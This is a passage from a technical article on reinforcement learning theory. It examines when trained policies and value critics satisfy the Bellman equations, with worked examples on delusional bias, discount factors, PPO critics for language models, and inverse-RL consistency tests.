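| $a_1$ in $s_1$ or $s_4$ | $\theta_2$ | 0.5 | 0.279 |
| $a_2$ in $s_1$ or $s_2$ | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | −1.6 | −0.188 |
| $a_2$ in $s_3$ or $s_4$ | $-\theta_1$ | 2 | 0.235 |
| $a_1$ in $s_2$ or $s_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program prefers $a_2$ in $s_2$ only if $\theta_1$ is positive, and in $s_3$ only if $\theta_1$ is negative. No greedy policy can therefore take $a_2$ in both states, so none can achieve the return of 2. The best representable policy takes $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_4$, for a return of $0.3 + 0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.5$. But Q-learning settles on a policy that takes $a_1$ in both $s_1$ and $s_4$, which has a return of only 0.3.

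The cause is the maximum in the Q-learning update. When the program updates the value of $a_2$ in $s_2$, it uses the highest value available in $s_3$, the value of $a_2$. This assumes a policy that takes $a_2$ in both states, but no such policy exists. The update still raises $\theta_1$, while the reward of 2 in $s_4$ lowers it, and the two effects balance at $\theta_1 \approx -0.235$. At that point, the value of $a_2$ in $s_4$ is 0.235, slightly below the 0.279 of $a_1$, so the policy does not collect the reward of 2.

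Lu and colleagues call this delusional bias, because the program learns from values that no policy it can represent could achieve. If Q-learning skips the inconsistent updates in this example, it finds the policy that earns 0.5. Their general solution keeps several candidate values for each action, together with the policy choices that each value depends on, and discards combinations that the network can't represent.

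Even the policy that earns 0.5 fails the optimality equation. It takes $a_1$ in $s_2$, for a return of 0, although $a_2$ would lead to $s_3$ and then to the reward of 2. A policy satisfies the equation only if changing its action in one state, while keeping its actions in all other states, never increases the return. Here, changing the action in $s_2$ requires a positive $\theta_1$, which also changes the actions in $s_3$ and $s_4$. Failing the equation therefore doesn't prove that training went wrong, since the best policy in a restricted class may fail it too.

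Lu and colleagues argue that larger networks do not remove the problem, because any network of fixed size can't represent some combination of choices in some environment. But a network large enough to represent every policy in a given environment has no delusional bias there, just as a table has none. Their proof therefore doesn't show how often large networks have the problem in practice. One possible symptom is that training with the wrong discount factor can give better results than training with the right one. They construct an example of this, and find that adjusting the discount factor helps in some Atari games.

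Policy iteration also loses its guarantee when it can't compute values exactly. Eshwar and colleagues note that even a linear approximation is enough for a greedy switch to make the policy worse. Their replacement restricts the value estimates so that they never fall from one round to the next and never exceed the policy's true values. The policy itself may still get worse, but never below the estimates. (The errors of learned value functions are the subject of the next section.)

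### An agent that cannot see the state

All the equations so far assume that the policy can react to the current state. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan studied what happens when different states look the same to the agent. In a version of the two-state example, the reward is +1 for changing state and −1 for staying, $\gamma = 0.5$, the starting state is random, and the agent can't tell which state it is in.

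"Swap" would earn 2, but it requires different actions in two states that look alike. A policy without memory can choose only the probability $p$ of going to state 1. The first reward averages 0 whatever $p$ is. After that, the process is in state 1 with probability $p$, so each later reward averages

$$(1-p)(2p-1) + p(1-2p) = -(2p-1)^2.$$

The discounts on the later steps add up to 1, so this is also the expected return. A fair coin toss earns 0, and always choosing the same action earns −1.

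The coin toss has value 0 in both states. Going to state 1 is worth +1 from state 0 and −1 from state 1, which averages to 0 because the process spends half its time in each state. Going to state 0 also averages 0. The two actions therefore tie, and the averaged values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation.

In an ordinary MDP, when two actions tie, the policy can always choose either one without lowering its return. Here, always choosing the same action lowers the return from 0 to −1. The averages depend on the policy, because the policy affects how often the process is in each state. An agent that always goes to state 1 will mostly be in state 1 already, where going to state 1 gives a reward of −1. Satisfying the equation therefore doesn't prove that a policy is optimal here.

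Policy iteration can't find the coin toss either if it starts from a policy that always takes the same action. Under "always go to 1", three quarters of the discounted visits are to state 1. If we weight the states by these visits, going to state 1 is worth −1.5 on average and going to state 0 is worth 0.5, so the algorithm switches to "always go to 0". By symmetry, it then switches back, and it alternates forever between these two policies, which each earn −1.

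An agent that remembers its last action avoids this problem. After the first step, it can infer its state from that action, so it can change state every time and earn an expected return of 1. If we treat the last action as the state, the environment is an ordinary MDP again. The value is 1 at the start and 2 afterward, and the optimality equation holds. The choice of state therefore affects whether a policy is consistent with a fixed reward, as it did when we could choose the reward.

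### Training for something other than the discounted return

A policy can also fail because training succeeded at a slightly different objective. The most common case is a bonus for randomness, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Add an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ to the original example, where state 1 has a reward of 1. The best policy under the soft Bellman equation goes to state 1 with probability

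$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5/\alpha}},$$

which is 0.62 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.993 for $\alpha = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 1$, its return without the bonus is 1.12 on average over the two starting states, whereas "always go to 1" earns 1.5. The policy fails the ordinary optimality equation for the training reward, but it satisfies the soft one exactly.

No change to the reward could replace the bonus, because without it a randomising policy is optimal only through ties. (*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) makes the same point about playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.)

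#### The missing discount factor

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters step by step in the direction that increases its return. For the discounted return, this direction is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where the gradient on the right is the change in the parameters that makes action $a_t$ more likely. Most programs leave out the factor $\gamma^t$, although they still use discounted action values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor would reduce the weight of step 500 to less than 1%, so the policy would learn very little from late steps.

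Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that without this factor, the update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent makes up to two decisions and earns 1 only if it takes the first action both times. Let $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$ be the probabilities of doing so, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The two components of the update are

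$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

If the update's components $F_1$ and $F_2$ came from a single objective, the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$. The first is $\gamma$ times the second, so they differ whenever $\gamma < 1$. But $F_1$ and $F_2$ are always positive, so the updates still lead toward the optimal policy even without a single objective.

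In a second example, training drives the policy toward the lowest possible return, both with and without discounting. The agent has to use the same probability $p$ of choosing action $a_1$ in every state, and $\gamma = 0$, so only the immediate reward counts. In the first state, $a_1$ earns 1 and $a_2$ earns −1. In the second, $a_1$ earns −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while $a_2$ earns 2 and leads to a reward of −100. Always choosing $a_1$ is best with or without discounting. But the first state contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the update and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$, so $p$ falls toward 0, and the return approaches −1 with discounting and −99 without.

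The correct discounted gradient would give the second state no weight, and the correct undiscounted gradient would include the later reward of 100. The common update gives the second state full weight but leaves out later rewards. This is harmful here because both states share one parameter. With separate parameters, the policy in each state would move toward that state's best action for $\gamma = 0$. Nota and Thomas note that neural networks and hidden states regularly cause states to share parameters.

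They also found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in the software library Stable Baselines left out the factor, and that only one of the accompanying papers mentioned it. In an October 2026 revision, they stress that their theorem doesn't cover the complete update of every algorithm. PPO, for instance, improves a substitute objective on a fixed batch of data. They add that methods without the factor work well in practice, though it remains unclear why. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return.

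Following the correct gradient of the discounted return can still lead to the wrong policy if the designer cares about the undiscounted return. Nota and Thomas describe a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the later reward is worth only 0.5 now, so the optimal policy takes the immediate reward. That policy satisfies the optimality equation for $\gamma = 0.5$ but has the lowest undiscounted return. Asking whether a policy is consistent with its training reward therefore makes sense only for a stated discount factor.

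### Objectives that no reward expresses

Sometimes there is no suitable reward to compare the policy with. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a reward can make all the policies a designer accepts optimal, and no others. In the two-state example, suppose the designer accepts "stay" and "swap" but rejects the two policies that always go to the same state. "Stay" and "swap" choose different actions in each state, so both can be optimal only if the two actions are equally good in both states, which makes all four policies optimal.

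Another of their examples is a grid in which the agent may go in any direction as long as it never turns. Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. For any given set, a linear program can find a suitable reward or show that there is none.

Each accepted policy is still optimal for some reward, as every policy is. But a reward that makes "stay" the only optimal policy penalises "swap", which the designer likes just as much. That reward fits the policy that training happened to produce, but it misrepresents the designer's objective.

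A richer description of the state can help here, as it can with hidden states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites such a construction for the example from Abel and colleagues. In the two-state version, the state would also record whether the agent's last action changed its position. If the agent is then rewarded for repeating that choice to move or stay, "stay" and "swap" have the highest return from either starting state. Each of the other two policies earns less from one of the starting states.

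#### Two discount factors

Objectives with different discount factors cause a related problem. In an example by Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent chooses every day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums:

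| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best of these plans is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, so it plays again and ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table. No single reward and discount factor can produce this ranking. With only one state, an action that is best today is best every day, so either "always play" or "always work" would have to be at least as good as any other plan.

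"Always work" is the best policy that ignores the past, but it fails the Bellman test because playing once before returning to work raises the total from 3.00 to 3.20. "Always play" is worse but passes, because working once and then returning to play gives only $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, which is less than 1. In an ordinary MDP, a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal, but this does not hold with two discount factors.

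Pitis proves that the conflict is general. If the objectives may have any discount factors, no combined preference can satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, keep today's plans acceptable tomorrow, and rank two options as equal whenever they are equal under every objective, all at once. Letting the reward depend on the past resolves the conflict and takes one extra parameter per objective. Pitis's earlier paper, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), shows that for a single set of preferences, a reward with a fixed discount factor may misstate the value of suboptimal policies, but some such reward always gives the optimal policy its correct value.

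#### Optimality without a reward

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that an optimal policy can exist even when no reward expresses the preferences it satisfies. In one example, some outcomes are an unacceptable risk, so any plan with no chance of them is better than any plan with some chance, however small. No finite reward expresses this preference, because a small enough probability of disaster would be worth accepting for a better result the rest of the time.

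The preference still has optimal policies, and they satisfy a recursive condition like the Bellman optimality equation. This condition compares the distributions of outcomes that follow from each action after each possible history, rather than expected rewards. A policy trained on such preferences can therefore be optimal at every step even though no reward function represents those preferences.

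## Does the value network trained alongside a policy satisfy the Bellman equation?

A value network trained alongside a policy usually satisfies the relevant Bellman equation, the evaluation equation, only approximately. Many algorithms, including PPO, train such a network, called the critic, to estimate the return that the current policy will collect from each state. Even a critic that satisfies the equation closely can be far from the true values.

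### What a critic learns

To improve the policy, the algorithm needs to know whether an action turned out better than the policy's average in that state. This difference is the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and the critic supplies the estimate of $V$. After each run, PPO computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat G_t = V(s_t) + \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

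and adjusts the critic to bring $V(s_t)$ closer to the target $\hat G_t$. The designer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the target is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, a sample of the right-hand side of the evaluation equation. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's estimates cancel and the target is the return that the run actually collected.

Neither target contains a maximum over actions, so the policy doesn't have to be greedy for the critic's values. In the two-state example, a perfect critic for a policy that tosses a fair coin gives the values 1/2 and 3/2. In either state, going to state 1 has an advantage of 1/4 and going to state 0 has an advantage of −1/4. As *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, the advantages under a perfect critic average zero in every state. The critic satisfies the evaluation equation exactly, but the coin toss isn't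 greedy for its values, because the greedy policy always goes to state 1.

The reverse can also happen, with a good policy next to a bad critic. If $\lambda = 1$, an error in $V(s)$ shifts the advantages of all actions in $s$ by the same number $c$. On average, this changes the policy gradient by

$$c \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = c\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A bad critic makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction. With $\lambda < 1$, the critic's errors can also change the direction.

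### Bellman error and value error

The Bellman error of a critic is the difference between the two sides of the evaluation equation. Its value error is the difference between its estimate and the policy's true value. Someone training a critic can estimate the first from data, but the second requires the true value function. If $\Delta(s)$ is the value error in state $s$, the Bellman error is

$$\epsilon(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s')\big],$$

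so errors in the same direction partly cancel. Consider "swap" with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the critic is too high by 1 in both states, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If it is too high by 1 in one state and too low by 1 in the other, the Bellman error is 1.99 in size, although the value errors are just as large as before.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the largest value error lies between the largest Bellman error divided by $1+\gamma$ and the largest Bellman error divided by $1-\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest Bellman error of 1 can accompany a largest value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

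Even this bound fails when data are missing. Suppose the data for "swap" with $\gamma = 0.5$ contain only the move from state 0 to state 1, with a reward of 0. The only equation to satisfy is then $V(0) = \tfrac12 V(1)$. The true values 2/3 and 4/3 satisfy it, but so do 500 and 1,000. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the policy can get from the data to a state and action that the data don't contain, infinitely many wrong value functions have zero Bellman error on all the data.

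To see whether this matters in practice, they trained value networks for fixed expert policies in five simulated robot tasks. The tasks and policies were deterministic, so they could compute the Bellman error exactly. They compared three methods:

- Bellman residual minimisation changes the network to reduce the Bellman error directly.
- Fitted Q-evaluation computes the right-hand side with a frozen copy of the network, trains the network toward it, and updates the copy from time to time.
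- The Monte Carlo method trains the network on observed returns and doesn't use the Bellman equation.

On a single run of 1,000 steps in the HalfCheetah task, with no transitions missing, the average Bellman errors were 0.41, 0.76 and 2.76 in that order. The average value errors were 23.39, 8.89 and 2.75, the opposite ranking.

They also collected data with increasingly noisy versions of the expert policy, but still estimated the value of the expert itself. The table gives the results for HalfCheetah, with the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

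| Noise in the data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

At the highest noise level, residual minimisation had about ten times less Bellman error than on the noise-free data, but its values were much less accurate. Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on every noisy dataset in all five tasks. Residual minimisation can reduce the Bellman error by changing its estimate for the next state, which may be missing from the data. Using a frozen copy of the network for that estimate prevents this. These networks could represent functions with low Bellman error, so the problem, unlike delusional bias, doesn't come from a network that is too small.

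Fujimoto and colleagues found that, on data from the policy itself, Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among networks trained by the same method. A falling Bellman error can therefore still indicate progress within one training run, but it can't show which of two methods has produced the more accurate critic.

### More than one solution in continuous states

Complete data leave the Bellman equation with only one solution when there are finitely many states and $\gamma < 1$, but may leave more than one when states are continuous. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) studies how to find the controller from a given cost in linear systems with quadratic costs, the reverse of Kalman's problem.

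Take Kalman's one-dimensional system with $a = b = q = r = 1$, so that $\dot x = x + u$ and the running cost is $x^2 + u^2$. If the lowest total cost has the form $px^2$, the Riccati equation is

$$1 + 2p - p^2 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 \pm \sqrt2.$$

The best control under either solution is $u = -px$, which gives $\dot x = (1-p)x$. The state shrinks to zero when $p \approx 2.41$, but when $p \approx -0.41$ it grows exponentially and the true cost is infinite. The second solution assigns a negative total cost even though the running cost is never negative. It still satisfies the Bellman optimality equation at every $x$, and its controller always takes the best action under it. An unstable controller therefore meets both conditions that would prove a policy optimal in a finite MDP with $\gamma < 1$.

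The earlier proof of uniqueness fails because it relies on the largest difference between two solutions. These two differ by $2\sqrt2\,x^2$, which has no largest value. Discounting doesn't help either. If costs at time $t$ have weight $e^{-t}$, the equation becomes $1 + p - p^2 = 0$, with the solutions 1.62 and −0.62, and again only the first controller is stable. (If the weight is $e^{-2t}$ or falls faster, neither is.)

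For $n$ state variables, You and colleagues construct solutions by choosing $n$ of the $2n$ eigenvectors of a certain matrix. They conclude that there are at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions, of which only one gives a stable controller. That is 2 for $n = 1$ and 184,756 for $n = 10$. This count is too high for some systems, because not every choice of eigenvectors gives a solution. For example, two unconnected systems like the one above, one with $a = 1$ and the other with $a = 2$, have two solutions each and therefore four quadratic solutions together, but the formula gives six. With $n$ unconnected systems that all have different positive values of $a$, there are $2^n$ quadratic solutions, or 1,024 for $n = 10$. If two of the systems are identical, there are infinitely many. The number can still grow exponentially with $n$, and only one solution gives a stable controller.

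Training can find the wrong solution to the Bellman equation. You et al. trained a small network on 10,000 states of a two-dimensional system until its mean squared Bellman error was below 0.0001. The network matched an unstable solution up to a constant, and its controller made the state diverge. The initial weights strongly affected which solution a network reached. They then designed a network whose output is always zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, which excludes the unstable solutions. On simulated cart-pole and drone tasks, both kinds of network reached a low Bellman error, but the ordinary one produced unstable controllers.

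These extra solutions arise because the value function also determines the controls. For a fixed controller $u = -kx$, the evaluation equation in the example is $1 + k^2 + 2(1-k)p = 0$, which has only one solution for $p$ unless $k = 1$. A critic for a separate, stabilising policy therefore avoids this ambiguity.

### Critics for language models

When PPO trains a language model to solve problems, the critic is usually another language model of about the same size, with an output layer that produces a single number. The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1$. The true value of a partial answer is then the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there. Researchers can estimate it by letting the model finish the same partial answer many times.

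*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated true values from 256 continuations per reasoning step, using a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only 65% during training. For most of training, the critic identified the best of five sampled next steps at close to the chance rate.

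These critics looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in returns. But a critic can score well just by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts the problem's solve rate at every step explains 81% of the variance, although it provides no information about individual steps.

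Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average result of nine extra continuations from each step. This put 70–90% of estimates within 0.05 of the true value. The method also trained better policies than PPO and matched PPO's best accuracy in less total time.

Other researchers tried to repair the critic. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes VC-PPO, a method from 2025. VC-PPO trains the critic on a fixed policy before the main training begins, and uses different values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy so that the final reward reaches early tokens. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem remains:

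- Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter critic on about 5,000 partial solutions. On new data its average error was 0.161 or 0.169, depending on $\lambda$. Simply using the average reward of 40 answers to the same problem gave 0.164. After training on the same data, the critic reached 0.152 to 0.158. (Some of this error is noise, since the reference values came from only 20 continuations each.)
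- Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for the same fixed policy. Larger critics were not reliably more accurate, and the results varied widely between random seeds. A critic chose the best of two candidate steps 60% of the time, the best of four 39% of the time and the best of eight 20% of the time, compared with chance rates of 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

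Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trace part of the problem to the training target. With $\lambda = 1$, every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward $R$. If the critic's predictions are $v_1, \dots, v_T$ and their average is $\bar v$, the loss is

$$\frac1T \sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac1T \sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The second term penalises any change in the prediction within an answer, even when the true value rises or falls sharply. With unlimited data, the best critic would still predict the true values, because different continuations of the same partial answer would have different rewards. But long partial answers rarely recur in training, so the critic is typically trained on only one outcome for each.

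Li and colleagues found the same flattening in a maze where they could compare the critic with the true values, and it was worse in larger mazes. In a language model, training the critic at only three or four widely spaced tokens per answer reduced its error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points in the answer. With this method, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 37.6% under ordinary PPO to 45.6%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 48.5% to 50.5%.

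Shan and colleagues argue that a single pass through a network may be too little computation to predict a value. Their critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It chose the best of eight steps 33% of the time, up from 20%, but each training iteration used about 2.1 times the computing resources of standard PPO.

Large critics remain in use. *T1* (2026), a system for long tasks in a computer terminal, trains a full-size critic before the first policy update and monitors it using explained variance, a measure that can miss errors within an answer. *S3AC* (2026) reports that the critic for a 35-billion-parameter model is more accurate early in training if it is first trained on data from policies of different strengths, though this advantage shrinks as training continues. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) instead estimates values from the policy's internal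 states.

### Training without a critic

Many developers have dropped the critic altogether. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after its use in the model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token in answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each token in a correct answer gets 1.73 and each token in an incorrect one gets −0.58, even if it didn't contribute to the mistake. A related method, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

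The group average estimates the value of the prompt, but nothing estimates the values of the partial answers that follow, so training produces no learned value function to test against the Bellman equation. Anyone with access to the model can still estimate the policy's true values by sampling continuations.

### What a critic reveals about its policy

A critic that violates the evaluation equation gives at least one wrong value, but the policy may still be optimal. In a finite environment with $\gamma < 1$, a critic that satisfies the equation everywhere gives the policy's true values, which every policy has, whether or not it is optimal.

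To test whether the policy is optimal for its training reward, we also have to compare actions. Any token with a positive advantage shows that the policy isn't optimal, and in a language model we can use the critic to estimate advantages because each token leads to a known next state. But if the critic's error can be as large as $e$ in each state, its comparison of two tokens can be wrong by $2e$. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the probability of success, so even small errors can make the critic rank two steps wrongly.

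In one common case, we don't need a critic to tell that a policy isn't optimal. As explained earlier, a model that samples its answers can be optimal only if all the answers it can write are equally good. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time is therefore not optimal for a reward that depends only on correctness.

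## How can a given policy be tested for consistency?

In a small environment with known transitions, a computer can decide exactly whether a policy is consistent. For a fixed reward, this requires solving one system of linear equations. If the reward may be any function of the state, it requires solving a linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Larger or partly unknown environments usually allow only approximate tests.

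### Testing against a fixed reward

To test a policy against its training reward, we solve the evaluation equation for $V^\pi$ and compute $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for every state and action. The policy is optimal if and only if no $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is larger than $V^\pi(s)$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this takes $n$ equations and $nk$ comparisons. For "swap" with the original reward, $Q^\pi$ for staying in state 1 is 5/3 and $V^\pi$ there is 4/3, so the policy is not optimal.

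The largest such gap, $g$, also limits the policy's total loss. The loss $V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of the gaps along a run of an optimal policy, so it is at most $g/(1-\gamma)$. For "swap" the bound is 2/3, which is exactly its loss from state 1. The bound also helps to choose a tolerance for rounding errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ignoring gaps below $10^{-6}$ can hide a loss of at most $10^{-4}$.

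### Testing for any state-only reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for taking action $a$ in every state. For a deterministic policy and a state-only reward $R$, the condition is

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

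The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the policy's value function $V$, so each row is the earlier comparison of two expected next-state values. We can therefore search for $V$ directly, without knowing the discount factor. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the comparison in the same way.

For each state $s$ and rejected action $b$, let $d_{s,b}$ be the list of probabilities $T(s' \mid s,\pi(s)) - T(s' \mid s,b)$, the difference between the chosen lottery over next states and the rejected one. The test is the linear program

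$$\text{maximise } m \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_{s,b}\cdot V \ge m \text{ for all } s, b, \qquad 0 \le V(s) \le 1.$$

Here $m$ is the smallest margin by which a chosen lottery beats an alternative. Without the bounds on $V$, we could make any positive margin as large as we liked by scaling $V$ up. A constant $V$ always gives $m = 0$, so the maximum $m$ is never negative. If it is positive, the policy is the only optimal one for the reward computed from $V$.

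For "always go to 1", the solution is $V = (0,1)$ with $m = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, this $V$ gives rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which are the original rewards minus a constant. For "swap", the constraints are $V(1) - V(0) \ge m$ and $V(0) - V(1) \ge m$. Adding them gives $0 \ge 2m$, so the maximum $m$ is 0.

If another action in a state leads to the same lottery as the policy's own action, the difference between the two lotteries is a list of zeros, and the maximum is 0 even if the policy's other choices are consistent. So we have to remove such duplicates before running the program.

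A maximum of 0 doesn't rule out a non-trivial value function with some ties. To look for one, we require every margin to be at least 0 and maximise the sum of all the margins. The sum can be positive if and only if some non-trivial value function fits the policy.

Ng and Russell's program also adds up margins, but it counts only the closest rival in each state, so it can return 0 even when another rival is strictly worse. They wanted to select one reward from many. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), they preferred a reward that clearly separates the policy from its rivals, and subtracted a penalty so that few states would have a non-zero reward.

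### A certificate of failure

When the maximum margin is 0, there is a short proof of the failure that anyone can check without running the program. It consists of weights $\lambda_{s,b} \ge 0$ on the comparisons, not all zero, for which the differences cancel:

$$\sum_{s,b} \lambda_{s,b}\, d_{s,b} = 0.$$

If some $V$ made every margin positive, the weighted sum of the margins would also be positive. But that sum equals $\big(\sum \lambda_{s,b}\, d_{s,b}\big)\cdot V$, which is 0. So if such weights exist, no $V$ can make every margin positive.

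Gordan's theorem, from 1873, guarantees that these weights exist whenever no $V$ makes all the margins positive. To prove it, let $C$ be the set of all weighted averages of the difference vectors. Suppose $C$ doesn't contain the zero vector, and let $V$ be the point of $C$ closest to zero. The line segment from $V$ to any difference vector $d$ lies in $C$, so moving along it can't bring us closer to zero. Therefore $d \cdot V \ge |V|^2 > 0$, and $V$ makes every margin positive. Shifting and rescaling this $V$ brings it between 0 and 1. So if no such $V$ exists, $C$ must contain zero, and the weights that average the difference vectors to zero are the certificate.

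In the two-state example, each policy makes two comparisons. The entries below refer to state 0 and state 1, in that order.

| Policy | Difference in state 0 | Difference in state 1 | Sum with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Always go to 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Stay | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Swap | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

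The weights need not be equal. In the earlier lottery example, the policy chose $x$ over $y$, and then an even chance of $y$ or $z$ over an even chance of $x$ or $z$. The second difference is half the size of the first and points the opposite way, so the two cancel with weights 1 and 2.

If a certificate gives a comparison a positive weight, that comparison must be a tie, because nonnegative margins with positive weights can have a weighted sum of 0 only if each margin is 0. If some certificate gives every comparison a positive weight, as for "swap" and "stay", only trivial value functions fit. If no certificate does, a related theorem by Stiemke guarantees that a non-trivial value function fits.

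*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes the outcomes geometrically. If zero lies outside $C$, some reward makes the policy strictly optimal. If zero lies on the boundary, the policy can be optimal only with ties. If zero lies in the interior, the paper concludes that no non-zero reward fits. This must mean that no non-constant reward fits, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal.

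### Cycles and sorting

With deterministic transitions, each difference vector has a 1 for the chosen next state and a −1 for the rejected one. We can draw an arrow from the chosen state to the rejected one. In a cycle of arrows, the 1 and the −1 at each state cancel, so a weight of 1 on each comparison in the cycle is a certificate. Conversely, every certificate contains a cycle, because the weights can cancel only if each state with a weighted arrow coming in also has one going out. We can therefore follow these arrows until a state repeats.

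A topological sort finds either a cycle or a suitable $V$. It repeatedly removes a state that has no incoming arrows from the remaining states, and gives each removed state a lower value than the one before. If the sort removes every state, the policy always moves to the available state with the highest value under $V$. If it stops before then, every remaining state has an incoming arrow from a remaining state, so following arrows backward leads to a cycle. The sort takes time proportional to the number of states and arrows.

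In the earlier example with four foods, the sort removes soup and then stops because the cookie, the carrot and the pizza form a cycle. If we treat these three as a single group, the arrow from soup to the cookie leads from one group to another, so a non-trivial value function exists. If all the arrows were inside groups, only trivial value functions would fit.

The same procedure tests for a final-outcome reward if the arrows connect final states, as in the toy coherence theorem.

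### Scoring policies that are nearly consistent

Suppose ten states each offer a choice between $x$ and $y$, and a policy chooses $x$ in nine of them and $y$ in one. The single exception creates a cycle that involves every comparison, so the policy gets the same result as "swap". A graded score can tell them apart. One option is to require each margin to be at least 1, but allow a shortfall $\xi_{s,b} \ge 0$, and minimise the average shortfall over the $N$ comparisons:

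$$\text{minimise } \frac1N \sum_{s,b} \xi_{s,b} \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_{s,b}\cdot V \ge 1 - \xi_{s,b}.$$

$V$ is unbounded. A constant $V$ has an average shortfall of 1, so the score is at most 1, and it is 0 if and only if some $V$ makes every margin positive. In the example, $V(x) - V(y) = 1$ leaves one shortfall of 2, for a score of 0.2. "Swap" and "stay" both score 1. Komanduru and Honorio use a version that allows no shortfall and minimises the total size of the rewards, which they note is a support vector machine, a standard method for separating data points.

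If the reward is given, we can instead measure how much the policy loses under it. *Reward Compatibility* defines the (non)compatibility of a reward $r$ with a policy as

$$\bar C(r) = J^*(r) - J^\pi(r),$$

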